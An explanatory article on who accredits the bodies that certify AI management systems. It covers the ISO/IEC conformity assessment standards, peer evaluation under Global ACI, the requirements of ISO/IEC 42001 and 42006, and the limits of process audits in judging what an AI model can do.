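# Who accredits the bodies that certify AI systems, and can they judge what AI models can do?

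## What is the difference between certifying an AI system and accrediting the certifier?

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment*, a public guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the everyday examples of a laboratory analysing a blood sample and a technician checking a fire extinguisher. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence can now buy the same kind of service. A private certifier examines the company or one of its products and issues a certificate. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, DAkkS in Germany or ANAB in the United States, examines the certifier. Accreditation bodies also examine one another under the worldwide organisation Global ACI.

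ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary shared across the field, distinguishes certification from accreditation, though people often use the words interchangeably. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines certification as a statement by an independent third party that an object meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a third-party statement about the certifier, laboratory or inspection body itself, conveying "formal demonstration of its competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific tasks. *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*, from the large certifier DNV, describes accreditation more simply as a "certification of the certifier". A chatbot company that advertises itself as "ISO accredited" is therefore using a term meant for bodies that assess others. It is also naming the wrong organisation, because ISO writes standards and, according to its *How to verify an accredited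 certification*, does not certify anyone or accredit certifiers.

ISO defines a specified requirement as a need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a technical specification, and it can be detailed or quite general. A certifier therefore certifies that a chatbot, or the company, meets a particular list of requirements, not that the chatbot is safe in general. The certificate's worth depends heavily on what is on the list.

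Accreditation covers only the activities and standards for which the accreditation body has found a certifier or laboratory competent. This list is called the scope of accreditation. Accreditation for information security audits, for example, does not show that a certifier is competent to audit AI management. Work outside the scope is unaccredited, even when a well-known accredited firm does it.

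ISO classifies assessments by how independent the assessor is. A company that declares its own product conforming makes a first-party statement. A customer who audits a supplier carries out a second-party assessment. A third party has no part in providing what is being assessed and no interest in it as a user. An outsider's work still counts as first-party if the outsider acts on the company's behalf and under its control. By that reading, a consultancy that tests an AI model under the developer's direction is doing first-party testing.

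### The activities and the standards behind them

ISO defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The result may be just a number. An inspector examines the object and also decides whether it conforms, either to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. An auditor collects information and evaluates it against requirements set before the audit. Validation and verification often concern claims. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

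To certify a system, the certifier reviews evidence from tests, inspections or audits, decides whether it demonstrates conformity, and issues a statement only if it does. Each kind of body has its own international standard, and writing on accreditation cites their numbers so often that a table is useful.

| Standard | Body that has to meet it | What the body does | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measures characteristics by a procedure | 2017 |
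| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examines an object and judges its conformity | 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audits an organisation's policies and processes | 2015 |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certifies the product, process or service itself | 2012 |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | Certifies an individual's competence | 2026 |
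| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Confirms claims | 2019 |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assesses and accredits all of the above | 2017 |

Some of these standards are changing. Inspection bodies have three years to move from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 to the new one, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* (2026) notes that the new ISO/IEC 17024 contains requirements on AI, but these concern the certifier's own use of AI as a tool. A successor to ISO/IEC 17065 had reached the final draft stage by August 2026, when DIN (2026), the German standards institute, opened it for public comment until 28 October.

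CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, sorts the standards involved in certification into five levels. For an AI management certificate, level 5 is ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems that the client company meets. Level 4 holds the extra rules for certifiers in a particular field, in this case ISO/IEC 42006, and level 3 holds the general rules for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Level 2 is the activity for which the certifier seeks accreditation, and level 1 is ISO/IEC 17011, which binds the accreditation body. A buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001" on a certificate sees only level 5, but whether the certifier was fit to issue it depends on levels 1 to 4.

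ISO allows an accreditation body's authority to come from government, from contracts or merely from market acceptance, but EU law is stricter. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by four specialists at DAkkS (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), describes a system of private assessment bodies under a single national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority.

### One company, four certificates

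A hypothetical company, Pellworth, trains its own language model and sells pharmacists a chatbot built on it. Pellworth could obtain four statements of conformity, and a pharmacist who glanced at the logos on its website might well assume they all mean the same thing.

The most likely is a management system certificate. An auditor visits Pellworth, reads its policies, interviews staff and samples records, and the certifier then confirms that the way Pellworth runs its AI work meets ISO/IEC 42001. The pharmacist learns that somebody at Pellworth is responsible for risks and that there is a procedure for handling them, but learns very little about the chatbot's answers. The clearest official statement of this limit concerns ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation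 Forum (IAF), whose role Global ACI took over in January 2026, explains that the requirements apply to the organisation's management system and not to its products. The certificate should give confidence that the organisation can consistently deliver conforming products, but it does not mean that every product conforms or that the product itself is certified. The same is true of AI management certificates, because the auditor is still examining an organisation.

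A product certificate would be about the chatbot. It needs a scheme, a set of rules that identifies what is being assessed, the requirements it must meet and the method of assessment. Suppose the scheme for pharmacy chatbots requires correct answers to 95% of a set of questions on drug interactions, and a notice that the user is talking to a machine. The pharmacist could then conclude that version 3 of the chatbot met those two requirements when the certifier assessed it. The certificate wouldn't show whether the underlying model could also write working malware, because neither requirement concerns that. It also wouldn't show whether version 4 meets the requirements, unless the scheme provides for surveillance, the repeated assessment that keeps a statement of conformity valid.

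Pellworth's head of testing might hold a personal certificate showing that she meets the competence requirements of a certification scheme for testers. It would not show that any test she has run was sound, and she would keep it if she left for a competitor.

Finally, an independent body could check a claim. If Pellworth announces that its chatbot answered 96% of 2,000 pharmacists' questions correctly in March, a verifier can confirm this from the records. If Pellworth claims that the chatbot will do as well on hospital wards, that claim calls for validation, which can establish only that it is plausible. Neither process determines whether Pellworth picked the questions that matter.

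Whatever the object, ISO notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

### A sound process and a right result

Regulators and safety researchers spend most effort on what harm someone could cause with a model like Pellworth's. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially at tasks that could cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy among the abilities to assess. Using such tests, researchers have found that leading models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols.

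Testers choose tasks, give the model instructions and tools, let it work, and score what it produces. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Testers can observe only performance, so when a model scores low, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Trying to bring it out, through better prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts, is called elicitation.

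For this reason, the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as the *Singapore Consensus* warns. Developers accept this too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that tests with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The developer still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

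According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), benchmarks may overstate a model's ability because modern training increasingly resembles the benchmarks themselves, and because test environments leave out the complications of real work. They may also understate it because elicitation is expensive, and because a model can fail through a refusal or an infrastructure problem unrelated to the skill being tested. The paper also separates two aims that a single score tends to blur. Estimating a model's average performance takes many runs, while finding the best it can do may take a few expensive attempts, with a person stepping in to clear incidental obstacles.

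Suppose an auditor visits Pellworth. Pellworth's written procedure requires two employees to run the model on 200 biology tasks before every release, a third to check the scoring and a manager to sign the report. The auditor samples three releases, finds the reports and signatures, talks to the staff and concludes that everything is in order. In the latest report, the model scored 12%. An outside team then tests the same model with a search tool, more time and its refusals removed, and it scores 60%.

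The auditor has made no mistake. Pellworth follows a sound, documented testing process, but its figure is still a badly wrong estimate of what the model can do. Somebody had to rerun the test in a different way to discover this, which takes skill in elicitation and access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI developers, lists access to the system separately from access to the organisation. At the second of its four assurance levels, auditors would get partial access to the inner workings of key models and could remove every safeguard. They would also read internal safety documents and interview staff, over at least a few months.

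There is still a serious case for auditing processes, because nobody can test software exhaustively. CEN-CENELEC says that under the EU's former rules for medical devices, assessment bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment, because the bodies thought checks on the finished product gave too little assurance. This seems right for ordinary faults, since a company that reviews its code and follows up complaints will probably ship fewer of them. The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, where the worry is less that the developer was careless than that it did not look hard enough. An auditor could also assess how well the developer elicited those capabilities, but would need to know what good elicitation looks like, which is most of the skill needed to judge the result.

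The standards also don't divide neatly into those that assess processes and those that assess results. Laboratory accreditation comes closest to assessing results. The *Joint ISO-ILAC-IAF Communique on the Management Systems Requirements of ISO/IEC 17025* (2017), from ISO, the IAF and ILAC, then the IAF's counterpart for laboratories, states that a laboratory that meets the standard has both the management system and the technical competence to deliver valid results consistently. Product certification falls somewhere between assessing processes and assessing results. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for the independent assessments that the EU's AI Act requires, because they include a review of the product's technical documentation and so go beyond an audit of a quality system. But accreditation under either standard attests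 to the body's competence, and nobody rechecks each figure the body produces.

A certifier can find a developer's procedures in order, an accreditation body can find the certifier's in order, and other accreditation bodies can find that body's in order, without any of them testing the model.

### When nobody has accredited the certifier

Certification without accreditation is legal and common. *Guidance on selection of CB* (2018), from India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, noted that no regulations governed certification bodies at the time. IAF's *Why Use an Accredited Management System Certification Body* (2024) says that accreditation is not mandatory in many countries. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, certifiers can choose whether to seek independent confirmation that they meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, and DNV notes that a certifier can offer accredited or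 non-accredited certification to management system standards. But where EU law requires a third-party assessment, only a notified body, which a member state has designated for the purpose, may carry it out.

An unaccredited certifier is not necessarily a bad one, as both IAF and ISO say. But it is harder for the reader to tell whether it is good, because nobody independent has checked whether its auditors know the field or whether it treats its paying clients impartially. According to the trade publication TheBigRedGuide, accredited certifiers may not sell both consultancy and certification. Accreditation bodies don't impose this rule on unaccredited firms, so Pellworth might buy advice on its AI policies and a certificate approving them from the same firm.

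Unaccredited certificates are also missing from IAF CertSearch, the global database for checking certificates, so the pharmacist who looks one up there will find nothing, whether the certifier is excellent or a fraud. They lack the recognition among foreign signatories that comes with accreditation under the international arrangement.

A certifier's name on an accreditation body's list is not quite enough either. IAF advises buyers to check whether the certifier's scope includes the standard they care about, and whether the arrangement recognises the accreditation body for that standard. A firm long accredited for ISO 9001 could sell Pellworth an AI management certificate though no accreditation body has assessed its ability to issue one.

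## Who checks the accreditation bodies?

Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation. UKAS assesses British certifiers and laboratories, and every few years a team from accreditation bodies in other countries assesses UKAS. A body that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each signatory treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own.

Global ACI, the worldwide association, works through six regional cooperations: EA in Europe, APAC in the Asia Pacific, IAAC in the Americas, ARAC in the Arab countries, AFRAC in Africa and SADCA in southern Africa. National bodies join these cooperations, though not strictly by geography. The Algerian, Egyptian and Israeli bodies have signed EA's arrangement, and IAF's records list ANAB, in the United States, under APAC. According to EA, Global ACI has 126 full members, all accreditation bodies, plus 14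 associates and 49 stakeholder members. Owners of private certification schemes can join as stakeholder members.

### Two associations become one

Until 2026, accreditation bodies had two worldwide associations. Since 1977, ILAC had brought together those that accredit laboratories, and since 1993, IAF had done the same for those that accredit certifiers, according to *IAF and ILAC merge to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2025), a notice from Spain's accreditation body, ENAC. ENAC sees no technical reason for the split, because accreditation bodies in almost every country do both kinds of work. The associations decided to merge in October 2019. Their successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, registered in New Zealand as a not-for-profit society on 6 December 2024 and took over both roles on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation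 Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

Little changed for certifiers and their clients, because existing accreditations were still recognized and the old IAF and ILAC marks stayed valid. In IAF's *GA Resolutions*, the two outgoing associations recommended that evaluators keep using the IAF and ILAC rules until Global ACI wrote its own. Global ACI's *Newsletter* gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a common mark.

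### What happens in a peer evaluation

Global ACI leaves the evaluation of national accreditation bodies to regional cooperations. ILAC did the same, delegating both the evaluations and the decisions about who could sign to the regional cooperations it recognised, according to an account published by the OECD. Global ACI evaluates the regional cooperations themselves through a similar process. EA is evaluated every four years, and its latest re-evaluation was due in the second half of 2026.

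The rules that APAC (2026) issued in February follow the international procedure. An accreditation body seeking recognition must have worked fully under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for such bodies, for at least three years. That includes taking a client through the whole cycle from application to re-accreditation with its own staff. It must also have accredited at least two clients in every scope and sub-scope for which it wants recognition. A scope is an activity, such as certifying management systems, and a sub-scope is usually one standard within that activity. The body applies at least six months ahead, and APAC's council for the arrangement votes on whether to go forward.

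A team leader then picks colleagues from a list of qualified evaluators, taking account of the scopes and sub-scopes under review, as guidance from APAC (2025) requires. Evaluators come from other accreditation bodies, which donate their time. The body under evaluation pays only expenses, so an evaluator has no fee to protect. But that body may well supply part of the team that assesses the evaluator's own employer a year or two later, which could make evaluators a little more lenient.

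The team reads the body's documents and then visits. According to IAAC's *Peer Evaluators*, evaluators also witness on-site assessments and analyse how the body reaches its accreditation decisions. When witnessing, they watch the body's own assessors examine a laboratory or certifier, but don't repeat the assessment themselves.

Every finding is either a nonconformity or a comment. A nonconformity means the body has broken a requirement of ISO/IEC 17011, the arrangement or its own management system. A comment means the body complies but could do better. The body responds with corrective actions, a review panel examines the report, and the council decides. Signatories are re-evaluated at least every four years, according to APAC.

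An accreditation body that fails badly can have its recognition suspended or withdrawn, and it can appeal. APAC doesn't recognise the accreditation services of a suspended member. Suspension therefore also harms certifiers and their clients, because the arrangement no longer covers their certificates even if their own work was sound.

In Europe, EA (2026) had 47 members in June 2026, 44 of which had signed its arrangement, and had scheduled 21 peer evaluations for the year. Teams had completed 12 by the end of June. Three were re-evaluations only, of the bodies of North Macedonia, Slovenia and Slovakia, and three more combined a re-evaluation with a new field. In five, teams assessed whether existing signatories, including UKAS, could add biobanking, the storage of biological samples for research. The last was an "extraordinary" evaluation of Montenegro's body, for which EA gives no reason.

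EA's council for the arrangement decides the outcome, at meetings or by electronic ballot. All ten bodies on its list of decisions for the first half of 2026 gained or kept recognition. That could be because the bodies are competent and can correct problems before the vote, or because the evaluators are lenient. Outsiders have trouble telling which. APAC, for example, keeps its evaluation reports confidential apart from limited disclosure to interested parties, and its evaluators must dispose of the papers within 31 days of the decision.

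### Is AI management certification on the list?

Passing a peer evaluation doesn't bring recognition for everything an accreditation body does. The arrangement sorts recognition by the same five levels that CEN-CENELEC uses, from ISO/IEC 17011 at level 1 to the standard the client must meet at level 5. For information security, level 2 is management system certification, level 3 is ISO/IEC 17021-1, level 4 is ISO/IEC 27006 and level 5 is ISO/IEC 27001.

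IAF's *Scopes* combines levels 2 and 3 into a main scope and uses levels 4 and 5 to define sub-scopes. Recognition for a main scope means certificates are "equally reliable", because the certifiers all meet the same standard. Recognition for a sub-scope means certificates are "equivalent", because the clients also meet the same standard as each other. Peers may therefore have agreed that an accreditation body can oversee certifiers of management systems in general without having agreed on anything about a new subject such as AI.

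By October 2025, APAC's rules for its regional arrangement included AI management systems as a sub-scope (APAC, 2025). At the worldwide level, IAF added two management system standards in 2025, for anti-bribery and compliance, but neither its resolutions of that year nor the list it left on closing contains ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. IAF recommended that Global ACI take over the schemes on that list unchanged. In April 2026 the training company deGRANDSON counted nine management standards with worldwide recognition, none of them for AI management (*The new Global ACI Accreditation is not available for all ISO Standards*). That month Global ACI recognised EA for two more sub-scopes, covering cash-and-carry wholesalers and the carbon footprint of products.

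Accreditation bodies began accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 before the standard was on the worldwide list. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that Canada's had accredited its first by September 2025. How much recognition such an accreditation has abroad is debatable. deGRANDSON holds that accreditation for a standard missing from the list has no international recognition, even when a signatory grants it. IAF's definitions also allow a milder reading, that the certifier still benefits from the main scope for management systems and lacks only the promise of equivalence for AI. On either reading, the world's accreditation bodies had not agreed by spring 2026 to treat British and Korean accreditations for AI management as equivalent.

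Biobanking shows how EA extends recognition to a new field. EA had trained evaluators and a working system for it by 2023, and its General Assembly put the arrangement into effect in May 2025, after Europe adopted the international standard as its own. A survey that year found at least nine national bodies willing to undergo evaluation, and EA will launch recognition when two have passed. Biobanking is a new main scope, so it needs more preparation than a sub-scope such as AI management. In both cases, though, evaluators can't assess a field until some accreditation bodies have started working in it.

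### One national body or several

EU law treats accreditation as a public function. Under Regulation 765/2008, a member state may have only one accreditation body, which must not operate for profit and which acts with public authority even if it is legally a private company. A certifier must normally apply to its own country's body and may go elsewhere only in limited cases, such as when that body doesn't offer the accreditation it needs. National bodies may not compete with one another, because the legislators regarded accreditation as the last level of control over certifiers and feared that competition would make it commercial.

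No accreditor holds such a monopoly in the United States. IAF's 2025 resolutions list three American signatories, ANAB, IAS and UAF, all of which gained recognition for anti-bribery certification within the same year. Its 2023 resolutions list a fourth, A2LA, for product certification. American certifiers can therefore choose who assesses them and, in principle, leave an accreditor they find too strict. Peer evaluation is the main protection against accreditors competing by being more lenient, because every signatory has to satisfy peers from abroad that it meets the same standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

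Competition between accreditation bodies also has advantages when a field is new. A certifier that wants accreditation for a standard published a few months ago can go to whichever body is ready first. If a country has only one body, and it is slow or poorly informed about AI, there is no domestic competitor whose work would reveal this. But a body may be ready first because its checks are less thorough.

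The European view shaped the new worldwide association too. EA pressed for a constitution under which national law takes precedence over Global ACI's requirements and Global ACI stays out of market competition. While this was unsettled, Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, held back. It sent only observers to the April meeting in Prague, and DAkkS (2026) explained that the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy would make the final decision on joining. On 23 September, after the worldwide arrangement had run for almost nine months without the accreditation body of Europe's largest economy, Global ACI (2026) announced that DAkkS had joined as a full member and signatory.

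### No treaty at the top

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) oversees accreditation bodies, which make up most of its members. It is an incorporated society under New Zealand law. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes it as "the single international authority" on accreditation. BIPM, which is based on a treaty that governments signed in 1875, consults Global ACI and holds joint meetings with it but doesn't supervise it. No AI regulator or safety institute supervises it either.

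Each government gives accreditation legal force through its own laws. The EU, for example, requires importers of steel, cement and some other goods to have the embedded carbon emissions verified by a body accredited under Regulation 765/2008. Outside such laws, the arrangement is an agreement among accreditation bodies about each other's work. UKAS describes its purpose as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". DAkkS says, more cautiously, that certificates are mutually recognised only if states refer to the arrangement in law or the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it by contract. A foreign ministry can therefore still insist on its own tests of a chatbot, whatever the accreditation bodies have signed.

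The same people also hold posts at several levels. EA's president chairs Global ACI's accreditation committee, and the chair of EA's council for the European arrangement is vice-chair of Global ACI's committee for the worldwide arrangement, in the same year that Global ACI was due to re-evaluate EA. I don't think this is a sign of corruption, because nearly everyone who understands accreditation well enough to judge it works for an accreditation body.

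### What a visiting peer can judge

APAC says that a peer evaluation establishes confidence in the accreditation body and "thereby" in the reports and certificates of the bodies it has accredited. Whether confidence in the accreditation body justifies confidence in those reports and certificates depends on what the evaluators can notice.

Suppose a peer evaluator visits the accreditation body behind Pellworth's AI management certificate. At the certifier's office, she watches an assessor review the files on its auditors, including one who read Pellworth's procedures and sampled its test reports months earlier. The evaluator is several steps removed from anyone who ran the model, but she can still tell whether the assessor asks for evidence or settles for vague answers, and whether the accreditation body ever turns a certifier down. Experience with food safety or lifts prepares her well enough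 for that. Now suppose the assessor accepts a two-day course as sufficient training for judging AI risks. An evaluator who knows the field would object, but one who has spent her career on food safety may not notice a problem, because the training record is complete.

EA groups its evaluators by activity. In June 2026 it held one refresher session for all evaluators authorised in management system certification, certification of persons, or validation and verification. Management system certification alone covers factory hygiene, bribery and information security, so an evaluator with that authorisation need not know anything about AI.

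APAC has no obvious shortage of evaluators overall. Its pool has 222 people, including technical experts (APAC, 2026), and re-evaluating 63 signatories every four years takes about 16 evaluations a year. But the region's accreditation bodies had granted 90,690 accredited scopes by September 2025, an average of more than 1,400 per signatory. A visiting team can witness only a tiny sample of the work behind those scopes, and the sample may not include AI.

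Defenders of the system would answer that nobody expects a peer evaluator to know every field. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to put people with the right technical knowledge on their assessment teams, and peer evaluators check that they do. Peer evaluation teams can also bring their own technical experts. In June 2025, APAC called for experts to join working groups on subjects that included AI, according to *APAC 2025 Annual Meeting* (2025), a report by JASANZ, the accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand.

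This is a good answer for established fields, partly because test results there can check the experts' judgments. APAC expects accredited laboratories to take part, where practicable, in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. If an assessor wrongly approves a laboratory that weighs metals badly, its results will eventually stand out. No similar test would expose an assessor who misjudged how well a certifier understands AI risk, because certifiers produce audit opinions rather than measurements.

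Even with experts and detailed rules, national bodies can differ in how they accredit. The EU's cybersecurity scheme for products such as chips and smartcards relies on accredited laboratories to evaluate the products' security. In April 2026 EA held a workshop with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, because national bodies had run into problems that needed a common approach, especially over how to accredit those laboratories and define their scopes. The bodies noticed the problems and met to discuss them, which counts in the system's favour, but this also means that they had begun accrediting laboratories before they agreed on how to do it.

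The gap is wider for capability evaluations because of how the arrangement divides its scopes. APAC's list splits management system certification into twenty sub-scopes, including one for AI, but has a single entry for all testing under ISO/IEC 17025, whether of concrete or software. An accreditation body would therefore already be recognized for testing when it accredited its first laboratory for AI capability tests, even if its peers had only ever watched it assess concrete laboratories.

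## How does a certifier of AI management get accredited?

A firm that wants to certify AI management systems must show an accreditation body that it meets ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. The accreditation body reads the firm's procedures, visits its office and watches its auditors examine a client. This assessment is probably the best chance to notice an auditor who doesn't understand AI, because the peer evaluators who check the accreditation body may never see any AI work.

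### What the client has to meet

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. The organisation must adopt policies and objectives for its AI work, make people responsible for it and keep improving how it manages that work. It must also assess the risks of its systems and their consequences for individuals and society. These include environmental, cultural and ethical consequences, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from ANSI, the American standards institute to which ANAB belongs.

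An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with particular risks. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, in which a seller of AI voice agents describes its own certification, groups them under headings that include data, the AI system life cycle, impact assessment, and relations with suppliers and customers. A company chooses controls to fit its risks and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and explains why it left out the others. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* calls the list a checklist and notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

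Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have committed to different things, and a customer would have to compare their statements of applicability to find out. 365agents publishes its certificate but gives its statement only to customers who ask for a deeper review.

### What the certifier has to meet

ISO/IEC 42006 came out on 7 July 2025, according to IEC (2025), nineteen months after the standard whose audits it governs.

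ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets strict rules on certifiers' independence. A certifier may not advise its AI clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections. It may use individual outside auditors and technical experts, but may not outsource the work to another firm. It also needs insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be a large sum for a firm that certifies the biggest technology companies.

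The demands on competence depend on a person's job at the certifier.

| Job at the certifier | What ISO/IEC 42006 requires |
|---|---|
| Reviewing applications, choosing the audit team, setting the audit time | Knowledge of ISO/IEC 42001, of the law on AI, of basic AI concepts and of the client's sector |
| Auditing | University-level education or equivalent training; at least four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work involving AI; 24 hours of audit training; ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years |
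| Leading the audit team | All of the above, plus an active part in every stage of three management system audits, under an auditor who has conducted at least three AI management audits |
| Reviewing audit reports, handling appeals | The same experience as an auditor and much the same knowledge |
| Taking the final decision | More general knowledge is enough if somebody else has reviewed the report |

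A former data protection officer who spent a year on AI projects would meet the work experience requirement for auditors. Few people had audited AI management when the standard appeared. Until the end of 2027, a prospective team leader may count three information security audits instead of the three AI audits normally required.

The members of the audit team must, between them, know about risk and impact assessment, biased data, software development and machine learning, and understand the client's "technical area". ISO/IEC defines a technical area by the field of AI, by its application, or by both. For Pellworth, the hypothetical company with the pharmacy chatbot, it would be language processing in healthcare. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

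For most of these subjects, ISO/IEC leaves the certifier to define how deep the knowledge must go. This suits a field that changes quickly, since a fixed syllabus would soon be out of date, but it also allows two certifiers to set quite different levels and both comply. The accreditation body then has to judge whether the chosen level is high enough, so its assessor needs to know the subject at least as well as the certifier does.

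Certifiers must follow the standard's annex on audit time, which limits how far they can compete by doing shorter audits. The figures for audit days are in the paid text, which ISO (2025) lists at 159 Swiss francs. According to the headings in the final draft by ISO/IEC, the certifier counts the people under the client's control who take part in the life cycle of its AI systems, converts that number into auditor days, and then adjusts for other factors. Separate rules cover yearly follow-up audits, recertification and clients with several sites. *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026), from NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, adds that the time depends on whether the client produces AI, develops or provides it, uses it, or does several of these.

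Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many interviews and records an auditor needs to get through. But a few dozen people can train a model with serious abilities, so headcount is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The adjustment factors may correct for some of this, but a longer audit still consists of interviews and records.

### From application to accreditation

ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes the accreditation procedure for certifiers of every kind of management system, including AI. A certifier that already holds ANAB accreditation for information security has to go through the initial assessment again to add AI management.

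The certifier first files an application with evidence that it meets the requirements, which for AI now include ISO/IEC 42006, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*. ANAB checks that it has competent assessors of its own available. It also announces the application and takes public comments for 30 days. Its website lists each applicant with the standard and date, so a competitor or an unhappy client can object.

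An assessor competent in the particular standard then reviews the certifier's documents and may ask for corrections. ANAB won't confirm any visit until this review is closed. The assessor could object at this stage that the certifier's definition of AI knowledge is inadequate, before any auditor has met a client.

The next step is the office assessment. By then the certifier must have audited its own work and have at least one complete client file, from the application to a draft certificate. It therefore has to audit its first AI client before it is accredited to do so. The assessors can use the file to ask why the certifier thought its auditors were competent for that client and how it set the number of audit days.

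ANAB's assessors also watch the certifier's team carry out a full initial audit of a client. The audit has two stages. The first mainly checks whether the client's management system is ready, and the second checks whether it works in practice. ANAB sends one assessor for each auditor, not counting technical experts, and reads the audit report afterwards. If a client refuses to let ANAB watch, the certifier has to remove the ANAB symbol from the client's certificate or withdraw the certificate.

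The assessors grade a nonconformity as major if it raises significant doubt about the credibility of the certifier's certificates, and as minor if it doesn't. The certifier has to find the cause of each nonconformity and correct it before ANAB's staff pass the case to a subcommittee, which has access to all the reports and decides by vote. The subcommittee can refuse accreditation, grant it, or grant it with conditions. The certifier can appeal, but only on whether ANAB followed its procedures.

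Accreditation lasts up to five years. ANAB normally returns to the certifier's office every year and witnesses at least one audit a year for each standard. It can watch a certifier more closely after complaints or sudden business growth, and it reassesses everything at the end of the cycle. JASANZ's *Exploring Accreditation Standards* describes a similar sequence in Australia and New Zealand, with a document review followed by office and witnessed assessments.

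The witnessed audit is the hardest of these steps to pass on paperwork alone, because the assessor can see whether an auditor asks a good follow-up question when a client's engineer gives an evasive answer. ANAB's assessor also picks which audits to watch, so the certifier can't simply offer its best team and easiest client. The weakness is that assessors watch few audits. A certifier with 200 AI clients might have one AI audit witnessed in a year, and the client might be a bank that uses a chatbot rather than a company that trains models.

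### The first accreditations

ANAB opened its AI programme in January 2024, a month after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, and ANSI soon counted 15 applicants. Schellman, an American compliance firm, says in its *ISO Certificate Directory* that it was the first certifier ANAB accredited under the programme. This must have happened by November 2024, when AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate that Schellman had issued.

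Britain moved more slowly. BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), a notice from an association of testing laboratories, reported in July 2024 that UKAS had six applicants for a pilot. UKAS was still deciding what its assessment teams needed to know, and its *Pilot accreditation update* shows that it had not finished when the number of applicants reached eight. Later, a first group of seven certifiers was nearing completion, with 12 more behind them, and UKAS invited technical experts to help. BSI (2025), the British standards body's certification business, announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first to pass. It already held an accreditation for AI management from RvA, the Dutch accreditation body.

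DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), BSI (2026) and LRQA later announced that they had also been accredited. Manufacturing Chemist (2026), a trade magazine, reported that ISOQAR had been accredited, and Sartoretto named MHM Advisory as Canada's first certifier.

| Accreditation body | Certifiers of AI management it has accredited |
|---|---|
| ANAB (United States) | Schellman (by November 2024), DEKRA (November 2025), DQS (February 2026), BSI (March 2026) |
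| Standards Council of Canada | MHM Advisory (by September 2025) |
| RvA (Netherlands) | BSI (by November 2025) |
| UKAS (Britain) | BSI (November 2025), ISOQAR (by March 2026), LRQA |

These announcements name seven different firms. The total number of accredited certifiers is probably higher, given how many had applied. ANAB and UKAS publish directories of the certifiers they have accredited. BSI appears three times because a certifier can hold accreditations from several countries, which helps with foreign customers.

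India's accreditation board, NABCB, decided not to divide AI accreditation into sectors, so a certifier that qualified through its work with banks holds the same accreditation as one that knows medical AI. Each certifier must still put together a competent team for each client, but a buyer can't tell from NABCB's list which sectors it has experience in.

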